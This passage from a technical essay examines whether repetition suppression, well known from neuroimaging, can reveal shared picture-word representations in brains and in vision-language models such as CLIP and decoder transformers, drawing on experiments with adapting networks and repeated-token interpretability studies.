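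In later visual areas, suppression faded with distance just as it did in V1, except in the motion area MT when the stimuli were moving dots. In that case the estimated spread was 1.78 patch widths, compared with 1.03 in V1, which suggests that MT added some suppression to what it inherited from earlier areas. For the orientation of gratings, Larsson and Harrison found no sign of suppression starting beyond V1. They caution that fMRI could have missed small contributions from later areas.

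Area V4 is not strongly selective for the direction of motion, yet its response depended on whether the direction repeated. A researcher with only the suppression data would have wrongly concluded that V4 represents direction. Increases in response also travelled downstream. At one intermediate distance, a repeated orientation raised the response in V1 and in most later areas.

Larsson and Harrison offer another explanation of the Sawamura result. Two images that drive an inferotemporal neuron equally may still differ in their edges and orientations. If most of the neuron's suppression comes from V1, which responds to those details, one image will only weakly suppress the response to the other. Barron and colleagues doubt that suppression inherited from earlier areas matters so much in later ones. They point out that the fusiform face area (a region that responds strongly to faces) shows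 suppression specific to faces, even though earlier areas should be adapting to the orientation of edges.

A picture and a word share almost no visual detail, so picture-to-word repetition rules out suppression inherited from early visual areas such as V1, but not suppression inherited from a later stage that both stimuli reach. If a picture and a word first converge in one region, and that region sends its output to three others, all four may show cross-modal suppression. Buckner and colleagues suggested something similar, that frontal cortex was partly driving the effect they found in temporal cortex. fMRI makes the source harder to identify because its signal follows the synaptic activity in a region more closely than the firing of its neurons, so the signal can drop because the region receives less input.

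### Repeats are easier to predict

In 2008, Summerfield and colleagues tested whether expectation could explain repetition suppression by showing pairs of faces and varying how often the second face repeated the first. In the fusiform face area, repeats reduced the response more when 75% of trials were repeats than when 25% were. If suppression came only from neuronal fatigue, the proportion of repeats in the rest of the session should not affect it. *Overlapping multivoxel patterns for two levels of visual expectation* (2013) replicated the effect, and other groups have found it with tones, voices, shapes and touch.

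Later experiments varied repetition and expectation separately, and most of them suggest two processes.

- In macaque inferotemporal cortex, neurons responded more strongly when an image broke a learned sequence, but expectation did not change how much they weakened to repeats.
- When people's attention was elsewhere, suppression from repetition persisted and suppression from expectation disappeared.
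- Magnetic recordings of the brain's response to tones showed an effect of repetition after 40–60 milliseconds and an effect of expectation after 100–200 milliseconds.
- In *Similar Expectation Effects for Immediate and Delayed Stimulus Repetitions* (2019), repetition lowered the response of the fusiform face area by 27% and a correct prediction lowered it by 16%. The two reductions added together with no significant interaction (p = .10).
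- Two EEG experiments found clear effects of repetition that expectation did not alter. *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating-Evoked Event-Related Potentials* (2025) used gratings, and *Discrete Repetition Effects for Visual Words Compared to Faces and Animals* (2025) used words, faces and animals.

Barron and colleagues describe the first three of these. Defenders of the prediction account can reply that the early and late effects are both mismatch signals, from different levels of the brain's hierarchy. Expectation suppression is less well established than repetition suppression. *Dissociable dynamic effects of expectation during statistical learning* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for it in vision may reflect surprise, attention, novelty or repetition.

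Expectation probably doesn't explain repetition suppression away, but that is less reassuring for concepts than for gratings. The effects of repetition alone tend to come early. *Discrete Repetition Effects* describes an EEG study in which expectation changed the response to repeated written words only after 300 milliseconds. That largely overlaps with the period from about 250 to 600 milliseconds in which Dirani and Pylkkänen's classifiers recognised concepts across words and pictures. The fMRI signal is too slow to separate the early effects of repetition from the later effects of expectation.

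The usual precaution is to show repeats and non-repeats equally often, but with many items this doesn't equalise expectation. Suppose an experiment uses 26 objects, and half of all pictures are followed by their own name. After a picture of a dog, "dog" has a probability of 0.5, and each of the other 25 words has a probability of 0.02. The repeated word is 25 times as likely as any other, and participants could learn this within a few minutes. To remove the difference, "dog" would have to follow a picture of a dog no more often than "teapot" does. Only one trial in 26 would then be a repeat, so the experiment would have to be very long.

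### Learned links between different things

Suppression between two stimuli can reflect a learned association rather than a shared concept. Some researchers teach people to associate two unrelated stimuli, then measure how much one suppresses the response to the other. Learning strengthens the connections between the neurons for each stimulus, so the researchers use the suppression to measure the memory. According to Barron and colleagues, this works for pairs that people have only imagined together, and for links between a stimulus and a reward.

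Suppression between a stimulus and its reward, which are different concepts, has the same form as suppression between a picture of a dog and the word "dog". Few pairs are as well practised as an everyday object and its name, so people should show suppression between the picture and the word whether or not their brains hold a common representation of the two.

Such a link could operate through covert naming. If participants silently name the picture, the printed word repeats one they have just produced. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* (2026) describes evidence that the brain can respond to a word somewhat as if it were a repeat when the reader has only expected it. Participants read sentences that strongly suggested one ending but finished with another. When the suggested word later appeared for the first time, it produced a reduced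 N400, an electrical response to words that shrinks when a word repeats. The reduction was smaller than for a real repeat. If expecting a word can have this effect, silently naming a picture could well do the same.

Mental imagery can also weaken the inference when a word comes before a picture. If words evoke partly visual information, as Dirani and Pylkkänen's results suggest, a photograph that follows the word "dog" repeats some of what the word evoked.

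A test for concepts has to give different results for "salt" after a picture of salt and "salt" after a picture of pepper, even though salt and pepper are closely associated. This holds even though association and shared representation may not really be alternatives. Barron and colleagues treat the suppression that appears after learning as a sign that the two representations now overlap, and a concept may be just a dense set of such links. The size of the effect alone can't distinguish identity from association, because a strong association might produce as much suppression as a weak identity. An experiment could teach people to pair dogs with an arbitrary word, such as "teapot", until they recalled it as readily as the real name. If a picture of a dog then suppressed the response to "teapot" as much as the response to "dog", the suppression would be a measure of association.

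### A check against mirror neurons

Researchers rarely know in advance which neurons a region contains, so they can seldom check whether an inference from suppression is correct. They can check it in macaques, where electrode recordings have established that three regions of the parietal and premotor cortex contain mirror neurons. If the four-step inference is sound, performing an action should weaken those regions' response to watching the same action.

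Sharma and Nelissen (2023), in *No Evidence for Cross-Modal fMRI Adaptation in Macaque Parieto-Premotor Mirror Neuron Regions*, trained two monkeys to reach out in the dark and either grasp a ball or touch a flat surface. After eight repetitions of one action, the monkey watched a four-second video of a person performing the same action or the other one. The analysis covered 672 of these sequences for one monkey and 720 for the other. None of the three regions responded differently to matching and non-matching videos. Depending on the region and monkey, the data were about three to seven times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

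The tasks were adequate. All three regions responded to performing the actions, and nearly all the measurements showed a response to watching them too. In an earlier experiment with the same actions and videos, classifiers had identified actions across the two modalities in these regions, even though the later suppression test failed there.

Sharma and Nelissen give several possible reasons. The large, lasting signal from performing an action could hide a small change in the response to the video. The neurons may also receive their visual and motor inputs by separate routes, which would leave few shared synapses to tire, as with the two images in the Sawamura experiment. Or the neurons' responses may not weaken with repetition at all. *Do monkey F5 mirror neurons show changes in firing rate* found no drop in firing when monkeys watched an action twice, only a slight, non-significant rise.

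Human studies have produced conflicting results. Barron and colleagues count evidence for human mirror neurons among the method's achievements, but of the seven human experiments that Sharma and Nelissen survey, four found suppression when people watched an action they had just performed, and three did not. The positive results also came from different brain regions, including the right parietal lobe and several parts of the inferior frontal gyrus.

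One of the positive studies, *fMRI Adaptation between Action Observation and Action Execution* (de la Rosa, Schillinger and colleagues, 2016), searched the whole brain in ten people. Participants pinched a button, or made the same pinch just below it, and then watched one of the two actions. In 52 voxels of the left inferior frontal gyrus, the response was lower when the action they watched matched the one they had performed. The researchers suggest that some earlier studies failed to find adaptation because they used symbolic gestures, such as those in rock-paper-scissors, whereas macaque mirror neurons prefer actions directed at objects. That can't explain the null result in the monkeys, because they grasped a real ball. The human experiment ran each combination of actions in a separate block of more than 15 minutes, so slow changes in the signal between blocks could have affected the comparison.

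The macaque result comes from two animals and one pair of modalities, moving and watching, which may share fewer inputs than seeing a picture and reading a word do. It still shows that a region can contain neurons that respond in both modalities, and permit decoding between them, without detectable cross-modal suppression.

### When repetition increases the response

Repetition sometimes raises a response instead of lowering it. *The suppression of repetition enhancement* (2013), a review of fMRI studies, identifies five conditions that favour an increase: recognising the stimulus, learning, attention, expectation and explicit memory. It concludes that no single model accounts for all the cases. Several of these conditions are hard to avoid when a participant sees a dog and then reads "dog". Repetition enhancement could also explain the rise in blood flow that Badgaiyan and colleagues saw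 in prefrontal areas linked to deliberate recall.

Repetition can increase some neural responses in a region while decreasing others. Kar and Krekelberg found that a considerable fraction of their recording sites responded more after repetition, though most responded less. In the whisker area of anaesthetised rats, 30% of adapting neurons briefly responded more strongly because inhibition recovered more slowly than excitation. Increases and decreases within a voxel can cancel. Suppose all 100 neurons for "dog" respond equally to both the picture and the word. If repetition cuts 60 of them to 70% of their original response and raises the other 40 to 145%, the total is still 42 + 58 = 100. The suppression index is 0, as it would be if the picture and the word shared no neurons.

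Barron and colleagues think enhancement is unlikely to invalidate the method. It affects a minority of neurons in most recordings, and in fMRI it tends to appear later than suppression and in different voxels. Still, it is one more reason not to treat an index of 0 as proof that two representations are separate.

### What careful design can rescue

Barron and colleagues know most of these objections and still defend the method. In their view, researchers can predict when suppression will occur without settling what causes it, as long as they control expectation and attention and are cautious about where the effect originates. They recommend mixing trial types at random within a session, making every transition between stimuli equally frequent, and using repeated and control items that are equally familiar. Comparisons with first presentations, like those in the nine-condition study, don't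 meet the last requirement.

The interval between repetitions also affects suppression. In one experiment, visual cortex showed suppression when a stimulus returned after 400 milliseconds but not after 6 seconds, while orbitofrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, showed it at both intervals. Testing at only one interval can therefore make one region look sensitive to a property and another look insensitive. Barron and colleagues advise against treating a null result as evidence of insensitivity for this reason. They also cite 72 repeats per condition as enough for reliable suppression in several regions, though one design detected it with as few as nine. The nine-condition study used 26 repeats per condition.

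Their most persuasive example concerns grid cells, neurons that help rats track their location. Each cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. If people have such cells, running in one direction should suppress the response to running in a direction 60° away, because a hexagonal pattern looks the same after a 60° turn. Researchers found this suppression in people moving through a virtual arena. It appeared at 60° but not at 45° or 90°, and it varied with running speed. General fatigue or a lapse of attention would not cause suppression specifically at 60°.

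The response to the word "dog" could weaken after a picture of a dog because of a shared concept, silent naming of the picture, a learned association or a correct guess about the word. Comparing different pictures would give a more distinctive prediction. If suppression follows meaning, the response to "dog" should weaken more after a picture of a wolf, which resembles a dog but rarely appears alongside one, than after a picture of a dog lead, which is unlike a dog but often accompanies one. If suppression follows association, the lead should weaken the response more.

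## What could make a model respond less to a repeated concept?

A neuron that has just fired may respond less for a while, so its response to a word can depend on what came before. In a standard artificial network, the weights are fixed after training, so a unit's activation depends only on the input the network is processing. A picture of a dog can therefore weaken the response to the word "dog" only if information from the picture reaches the part of the network that processes the word. CLIP has no route for that information. Decoder models have one, but it can raise the response as well as lower it.

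### Two encoders without a memory

Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020) added fatigue to an image-recognition network in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*. They describe the original network's activations as "a fixed function of the input image". The activations of each CLIP encoder are likewise a fixed function of its own input. The text encoder never receives the picture, so its vector for "dog" is the same after a picture of a dog, a picture of a teapot or no picture. R_repeat therefore equals R_unrelated for every unit in the text encoder and every direction in the common space, and SI = 0.

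This result is the same however much the encoders share. Suppose that photographs of dogs and the word "dog" both have a projection of 5 on some direction in the common space. SI is (5 − 5)/5 = 0. If the photographs instead have a projection of 0 and the word still has a projection of 5, SI is also 0. A missing effect in the brain is hard to interpret because several things could have hidden it, but in CLIP the missing effect follows from the design, and an untrained copy of the model would give the same result.

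A researcher could get around this by putting both items into one input, such as a photograph of a dog with the word "dog" printed underneath. In a vision transformer, each image patch can use information from every other patch, so the patches containing the word might respond differently under a dog than under a teapot. But the text encoder would not be used, so the experiment could show only how the image encoder handles two kinds of image.

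### How a picture reaches a later word

In a decoder model, the activation of a unit at the position of "dog" is a function F of the word and of everything before it in the sequence:

SI = [F("dog", teapot picture) − F("dog", dog picture)] / F("dog", teapot picture)

Both terms of the index come from the same weights, and rerunning either sequence gives the same activation, apart from rounding. The index therefore compares the model's responses to one word in two contexts. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes the same dependence on context for the tokens that vision-language models generate, whose probabilities are conditional on the images, the question and the output so far. Models such as Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision also accept several images in one sequence, so a researcher could run a series of trials in a single input.

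Attention is what connects the picture to the word. For one attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each layer), the calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. A value is the content that a position makes available to others. At the position of "dog", the calculation goes as follows:

1. The head takes the dot product of the word's query with the key at each position and divides it by √d. A higher score means a better match.
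2. The mask M adds 0 to the scores of the word itself and earlier positions, and minus infinity to those of later positions.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Later positions get a weight of 0.
4. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and a learned matrix converts the total into an update to the residual stream at "dog".

Suppose the vector for "dog" has a projection of 10 on some direction, and a head gives the image tokens a total weight of 0.25. After a picture of a teapot, the image tokens' values have no component along that direction, so the projection stays at 10. If the values from a dog picture have a component of −4, the projection becomes 10 + 0.25 × (−4) = 9, and SI = 0.1. If they have a component of +4, it becomes 11, and SI = −0.1. The attention formula doesn't make either sign more likely. Training determines the matrices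 that produce the values, and so determines whether a repeat lowers the response, raises it or leaves it unchanged.

A response can also fall because a head's attention weights sum to 1. For example, a direction might get all its activation from earlier text, whose values contribute 5, and none from the picture. When "dog" follows a picture of a teapot, the head gives that text a weight of 0.8, so the activation is 4. The keys from a dog picture match the query from "dog" better, so the picture gets more weight, the text's weight drops to 0.4, and the activation is 2. SI is 0.5, although the direction might represent something unrelated to dogs, such as the tense of the sentence.

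These effects accumulate over layers. The vector for "dog" starts out the same in every context, because the model looks it up in a table, so SI is 0 until the first attention layer. After that, each layer works on a vector that may already contain information from the picture. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, write that image tokens do not modify the keys or values of text tokens. That is right within a single layer, but the next layer computes the word's keys and values from the updated vector. The words between the picture and "dog" can also pick up information from the picture and pass it on. A unit in layer 20 may thus respond less only because something in layer 5 changed its input, which is inherited suppression. (Normalisation between layers can also shrink one projection when others grow.)

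A neuron gradually recovers from repetition, but a decoder model stores the keys and values of a picture and doesn't change them afterwards, so the picture is as available 1,000 tokens later as it was at first. The response may still depend on the distance between the picture and the word, because attention takes position into account and the tokens in between also take up attention weight. Starting a new sequence removes every trace of the picture. If many trials share a sequence, however, the response to each word could depend on every earlier picture, including dogs from much earlier trials.

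### When the word comes first

In a decoder model, the order of the picture and the word determines which activations can change. If the picture comes first, the causal mask prevents its tokens from attending to the word, so the word can't change them. If the word comes first, it can change the image tokens as they pass through the language model, but not the output of a separate vision encoder, which has only the image as input. A suppression index for the vision encoder would be 0 in either order, for the same reason as in CLIP, even when the index for the same picture is nonzero a few layers into the language model.

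Liu and colleagues tested whether text placed before an image changes the image tokens in LLaVA-OneVision. In one task, they compared the values of image tokens to find the point in one photograph that corresponds to a marked point in another, such as the same ear on two different dogs. Without any text, the best set of values scored 46.1. Putting the name of the object's class before the image raised the score to 46.5, while an irrelevant sentence about croissants and tea lowered it to 45.8 and the name of the wrong class lowered it to 44.9.

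The differences are small, but their ordering suggests that the content of the text matters. The effect was larger when the text described the scene. For photographs of motorways at night, a correct description raised the score for labelling the parts of the image from 63.4 to 68.2, and an incorrect one lowered it to 62.1. All these scores measure how useful the image tokens are for a task. A feature could become more useful while its activation rises, falls or stays the same, so the results show that a word can affect how a model processes a later picture, but not whether it raises or lowers the activation of a feature.

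Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, measured how far text moved an object's image tokens along the directions for its own shape and colour. They gave Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 simple images of coloured shapes, with the text before the image. They calculated the directions from images without any text. For "heart", for example, they averaged the image tokens of all hearts and subtracted the average for all objects.

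- The instruction to focus on shape raised the projection on each object's own shape, compared with a text that merely described the objects. It hardly affected colour. The instruction to focus on colour did the reverse.
- When two objects overlapped, asking about the one in front gave higher projections on its shape and colour than asking about the one behind.
- Asking what was to the left of a blue square strengthened the shape and colour of the object there, mainly in late layers.

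Projections on shapes and colours absent from the image changed little. None of the three tests repeated a concept. The text referred to "the shape", or to whatever was to the left of the square, without naming the heart, whose tokens changed. If we still treat the relevant text as the repeat, increases like these would give a negative suppression index.

Song and colleagues gave the models texts that named objects, as controls in another experiment. They trained classifiers to tell from an object's tokens whether the question was about that object. The classifiers did well in the middle and late layers when a question came before the image. They stayed at chance (50%) when the text was a caption listing every object in the image, or a list of objects that weren't there. Song and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning an object does not produce the change, but these controls can't establish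 that. A caption that mentions every object doesn't indicate which one the original question was about, so a classifier would be at chance however strongly a mention affected the tokens. They did not test a text that mentions one of the objects without including a question, which is what a repetition experiment would use.

Researchers can't always choose whether the image or the text comes first. Song and colleagues note that several vision-language models require the image to come before the text, so a word can't affect the response to the picture in those models. Other designs loosen the causal mask. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) argues that the mask shouldn't be applied to image tokens because it conflicts with how the vision encoder has already combined information from across the image. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) proposes "modality-mutual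 attention", in which image tokens can draw on text that comes after them. In such a model, the word "dog" could change the response to a picture that preceded it, so researchers couldn't assume that the response to the first presentation was unaffected by the second.

### Networks built to adapt

A researcher who wants a network to show fatigue has to add it. Vinken and colleagues did this with AlexNet, an image-recognition network with eight layers. They gave every unit outside the final layer an adaptation state s, which builds up while the unit is active and reduces its response r. At each time step t,

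s_t = α·s_(t−1) + (1 − α)·r_(t−1)

r_t = σ(b + W·x_t − β·s_t)

Here x_t is the input to the unit, W its weights and b a constant. The function σ replaces negative results with 0. The constant α sets how slowly the state changes, and β sets how strongly the state suppresses the response. Vinken and colleagues chose α = 0.96 and β = 0.7 without fitting them to data.

Suppose the input would normally produce a response of 10. The state starts at 0, so the first response is 10. The state then rises to 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so the second response is 10 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 9.72. If the input continues, the response settles at about 5.9. Without input, the state shrinks by 4% per step, so it halves in about 17 steps.

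#### What fatigue alone can produce

The network reproduced several effects recorded in animals. For example, it responded less to a face when the same face came before it than when a different one did. The difference in the fifth layer was 0.07 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.11 in macaque neurons.

Fatigue in the network could look like expectation. Vinken and colleagues showed a network one image in 90% of trials and another in 10%, as researchers had done with rats. Such experiments also use a control sequence, in which ten images appear equally often, to separate surprise from repetition. The rare image is equally rare in both sequences but breaks a pattern only in the first. The network makes no predictions, yet its higher layers responded more to the rare image in the first sequence, a result that resembles surprise. The response was weaker in the control sequence because the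 eight additional images had fatigued more of the units that the rare image relies on.

Fatigue could also raise responses. In deep layers, units that strongly preferred male faces responded more after a female face, probably because the units that inhibit them respond to female faces and had become fatigued.

The network also reproduced the macaque result of Sawamura and colleagues, in which suppression depended on more than how strongly a neuron had just fired. In the first layer, the more active a unit had been, the more it was suppressed. In the deepest layers this link was much weaker, and a repeated image produced more suppression than a different one even in units that had responded equally to both. A deep unit gets much of its suppression from earlier layers, where the two images activate different units. This supports Larsson and Harrison's explanation of the macaque result.

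Vinken and colleagues also built versions with fatigue in only one layer. The layers after it showed suppression of about the same size, although their units had no fatigue. Some responses increased, but only in those later layers.

The network is in one respect better than a brain for testing whether suppression measures overlap, because all its activations are known. If it does, images that evoke similar activation patterns should suppress each other more. Vinken and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs and found only a slight correlation in most layers, and none of the expected kind in the fifth, for reasons they could not identify. Average suppression was therefore a poor measure of how much two representations overlapped, even in a network where every unit's response weakens with use in the same way.

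#### Learning to adapt

Training can produce suppression if suppression helps with the task. Vinken and colleagues trained a smaller network to recognise doodles hidden in noise, after showing it the noise alone. Training could make β positive, which suppresses responses, or negative, which increases them. β became positive, most strongly in the first two layers, and the resulting suppression made the doodles easier to recognise by subtracting the familiar noise. The network recognised 97.9% of the doodles, compared with 74.8% for a network without adaptation.

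Adding recurrent connections, which feed a layer's activations back into it at the next step, worked just as well on the same kind of noise. The recurrent network did much worse when the noise changed, for example from Gaussian to uniform. It showed repetition suppression only at some network sizes, so a network can use earlier input without responding less to repeats. Adaptation can also occur without fatigue. *Neuronal Adaptation* (Mayo and Smith, 2017) describes a model that reproduces adaptation in visual cortex using recurrent connections whose weights never change.

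Researchers have since compared three mechanisms on a similar task, with handwritten digits at different contrasts. Each network used the subtraction above, recurrent connections, or divisive normalisation, which scales down a unit's response according to its recent activity. All three networks recognised digits better after seeing the same noise. A network with none of these mechanisms did not improve, because it processed each image independently.

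With enough time steps, subtraction and division came closest to the human results, in which seeing the noise first helped with high-contrast digits but not with faint ones. Division was also the most robust when the noise shifted by a few pixels, while recurrence gave the highest overall accuracy. During the repeated noise, activations fell in the networks that used subtraction or division and rose in the recurrent ones, even though the input and task were the same.

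Other researchers have reused the update rule with different settings. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* adds a version with two adaptation states, one faster than the other. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* uses a β of 0.06 and notes that a negative β would make activity increase later responses. Changing the sign of β would therefore reverse the suppression index without changing what any unit represents.

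Researchers can also impose suppression directly. In *Bridging the gap between EEG and DCNNs reveals a fatigue mechanism*, Lu and Ku (2023) altered the activations of a face-recognition network to imitate repetition. One version reduced the strongest activations most, as fatigue would, and the other silenced the weakest, as sharpening would. The fatigue version resembled human EEG recordings much more closely. This is evidence about the brain, since the network did not produce the suppression itself.

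None of these networks processes text. If a researcher added the same kind of fatigue to CLIP, a picture couldn't fatigue any unit in the text encoder. It could affect the response to a word only in the common space, where both inputs arrive. Suppression there would depend on how far the picture and the word activate the same units, as the neuroimaging argument assumes, but adding fatigue would change the model that the researcher set out to study.

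### Three constructed networks

The following networks are hypothetical and small enough to describe completely. In each, the researcher presents a picture of a dog or a teapot, then the word "dog", and measures one unit's response to the word.

Network A has a unit that responds only to the word. Its response is max(0, 1 − p), where p is how strongly the network predicts the word "dog". A teapot sets p to 0, so the response is 1. A picture of a dog sets p to 0.6, so the response is 0.4, and SI = (1 − 0.4)/1 = 0.6. A separate unit, which responds only to pictures of dogs, supplies the prediction. No unit responds to both the picture and the word. (A direction that added the two units together would respond to both, but nothing in the network uses that sum.)

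Network B has a unit that responds with 1 to pictures of dogs and to the word "dog". No path connects the two presentations, so the response to the word is 1 after either picture, and SI = 0.

Network C has the same shared unit, but the unit also adds 0.3 times its earlier activation to its current activation. The response is 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1 after a teapot and 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 after a dog, so SI is (1 − 1.3)/1 = −0.3.

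| Constructed network | Does one unit respond to both? | Response to "dog" after a teapot | Response to "dog" after a dog | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 1 | 1.3 | −0.3 |

A researcher who applied the inference from neuroimaging would find a shared representation in the only network without one.

All three could occur in real models. Network B matches CLIP's common space, and also a decoder model that receives the picture and the word in separate sequences. Network C needs only an attention head that copies the dog feature from the image tokens to the word. Transformer layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so copying naturally makes the feature stronger. For Network A, a decoder model predicts "dog" at the position just before the word, and attention can carry that prediction forward, but the model would also have to learn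 to subtract it. Training rewards good predictions of the next token, which doesn't by itself require any unit to represent the error in the last prediction.

If network C subtracted 0.3 of its earlier activation instead of adding it, SI would be 0.3 and the inference would be correct, even though the shared unit would be the same in both versions. Suppression therefore measures the effect of the connection between the two presentations, which may or may not involve a shared unit.

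### How much should a drop count?

Network A shows that suppression doesn't prove that a unit is shared, but suppression can still be useful evidence. Its usefulness depends on how often it occurs with shared units compared with unshared ones.

Take some made-up figures. Before the experiment, a researcher thinks it equally likely that a unit is shared or unshared. Suppression occurs in 70% of shared cases and 50% of unshared ones. If the researcher then finds suppression, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the unit is shared:

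(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35/0.60 ≈ 0.58

The researcher's confidence rises from 50% to 58%. Finding no suppression would lower it to 0.15/0.40, or about 38%.

The 50% for unshared units is what we would expect if "suppression" meant any drop at all. Nearly every activation in a decoder model could change somewhat when the picture changes, and if the changes have nothing to do with the concept, about half of them will be decreases. Running the same input again gives the same numbers, so repeated measurements can't filter out these decreases as noise. The researcher would have to average over many different pictures and words, and set a threshold for how large a drop counts.

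With these figures, each independent positive result multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so it would take nine to raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to above 95%. Ten pictures of dogs shown to one model wouldn't count as ten independent results, because a learned prediction like network A's would lower the response after every one of them.

Ruling out other causes of suppression helps much more. If controls for prediction and association cut the rate of suppression among unshared units from 50% to 10% and left the rate among shared units at 70%, a single positive result would raise a researcher's confidence that a unit is shared from 50% to about 88%. No control would help with CLIP, because suppression never occurs there whether or not a unit is shared, so the researcher's confidence would stay at 50%.

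Suppression could also be evidence against a shared unit. If most shared units behaved like network C, suppression might occur in only 30% of shared cases but 50% of unshared ones. Finding it would then lower the researcher's confidence that the unit is shared to 38%.

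## What happens inside trained models when content is repeated?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a cross-modal suppression experiment on a vision-language model, so we don't know how often suppression occurs in shared or unshared units. *Functional Imaging of Conceptual Representations* tested for it in people by presenting the same objects in every pairing of picture, written word and spoken word. The closest evidence from models comes from experiments with repeated text, text that precedes an image, and sentences that share a grammatical structure across languages. In these experiments, repetition often raises activations, and it lowers the score of a possible output more often than the response of a unit.

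### Long runs of one word

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines an extreme case, where one token repeats hundreds or thousands of times. In LLaMA-2, the residual-stream vectors of the repeated tokens grew longer as the repeats accumulated, until they were about as long as the vector of the first token in a sequence. Many attention heads give the first token a large weight, whatever it is, and researchers call it an attention sink. A head's weights must sum to 1, and the first token absorbs weight that isn't useful elsewhere.

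The repeated tokens' representations grow because the model processes them like first tokens. The first attention layer identifies the first token by the fact that it can attend only to itself. Suppose five other tokens precede 1,000 repeats of "dog", and a head attends equally to all 1,005 tokens. The first five get about 0.5% of the weight and the copies of "dog" get the rest, so the head's output is almost the same as for a single "dog" at the start of a sequence. Yona and colleagues prove that the last repeat's representation converges to that of a lone token as the number of repeats grows.

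A few units in the next layers, called sink neurons, respond to the mark and lengthen the vector. Setting these units to 0 shortened the vectors of both the first token and the repeated ones. The effect required 450 repeats in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Repeating some words, such as "dust", did not produce it in LLaMA-2.

One picture and one word are far too little repetition to cause this, but the first token's special status could still distort the results of a suppression experiment. If "dog" is the first token and appears again ten tokens later, its vector will usually be much shorter the second time. That would look like strong suppression, but an unrepeated word such as "teapot" would also have a short vector in the later position. The experiment therefore has to compare the same word in the same position after different content.

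### Units that respond more during repetition

Language models sometimes fall into loops, repeating the same passage. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for units involved in these loops in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model. They collected 1,000 texts containing a loop from each model. For every unit in the multilayer perceptrons, they measured how much the average activation changed from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the next 30.

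A small number of units became much more active, and the top four in Gemma-2B grew more active as the loop continued. Most of these units were in the middle and final layers. Setting the units with the largest increases to 0 reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Adding 1 to their activations caused more loops than doing the same to random units, although random units caused many loops too. In one example, the model first finished its sentence and then began repeating text from before the intervention.

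These results don't show that increases are more common than decreases, because Hiraoka and Inui selected units for their increases. They did not test units that respond less during a loop, for which the same subtraction gives a negative number. The tokens after the onset also come later in the text and may be different words, so the change in activation could partly reflect position or content. The interventions are better evidence, but only about how the units affect the output.

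Averaging over 1,000 different texts also favours units that respond to the repetition of almost anything. Such a unit would respond more to the second "dog" than to the first, and would show the same increase for "teapot". It could have a large negative suppression index without representing either concept.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified one feature at a time and called it a repetition feature if the model's text then became repetitive enough. Switching these features off reduced repetition. This method selects features that cause repetition, which may not be the ones that respond to it. A feature could push the model towards repetition while being equally active for new and repeated input.

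A head's role in repetition can also depend on how the repetition began. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting Pythia models to produce exactly the same loop. In one, the model began looping after ordinary human-written text, and in the other, the prompt contained the repeated passage twice. For each head, they estimated how much its output favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely alternative.

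In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 8 favoured the loop after ordinary text and opposed it when the prompt was already repetitive. A head in layer 9 contributed most around the second cycle and then less and less in both conditions, and its contribution eventually became negative with the repetitive prompt. This contribution measures how far the head's output favours one token over another, not how active the head is, so a head that opposes the loop may be as active as one that supports it.

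Each cycle also made the next token more probable in both conditions, and the increase was steepest when the prompt was already repetitive. Surprisal therefore fell as repetition increased, as it usually does in experiments on people.

### A head that lowers a repeated name

Some attention heads learn to lower the score of repeated content. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through training to see how the models learn to avoid "John". They measured the logit of each name, the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities.

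During training, the models got worse at choosing the correct name before they improved. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia 160M preferred the correct name on only 32% of prompts, when guessing would give 50%. At this stage, a set of attention heads copied the repeated name towards the output. When Dahiya and Blondin changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. Replacing the heads' output with an average from prompts without a repeated name raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.18 to 0.80, depending on the model.

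A head that suppresses the repeated name develops later. The table compares this head at the low point of accuracy and at the end of training.

| Model | Attention to the second mention, low point → end | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit, low point → end | Improvement recovered by transplanting the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.03 → −6.22 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.005 → −2.10 | 68% |
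| Pythia 1B | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.03 → −7.27 | 41% |

For the last column, the researchers copied only the head's final parameters into the early model. The percentages are shares of the total improvement in the gap between the two names' logits. One head accounts for a good deal of the improvement, but other components clearly contribute. The fully trained models still chose the correct name on 78% to 99% of prompts when the researchers replaced the head's output with an average.

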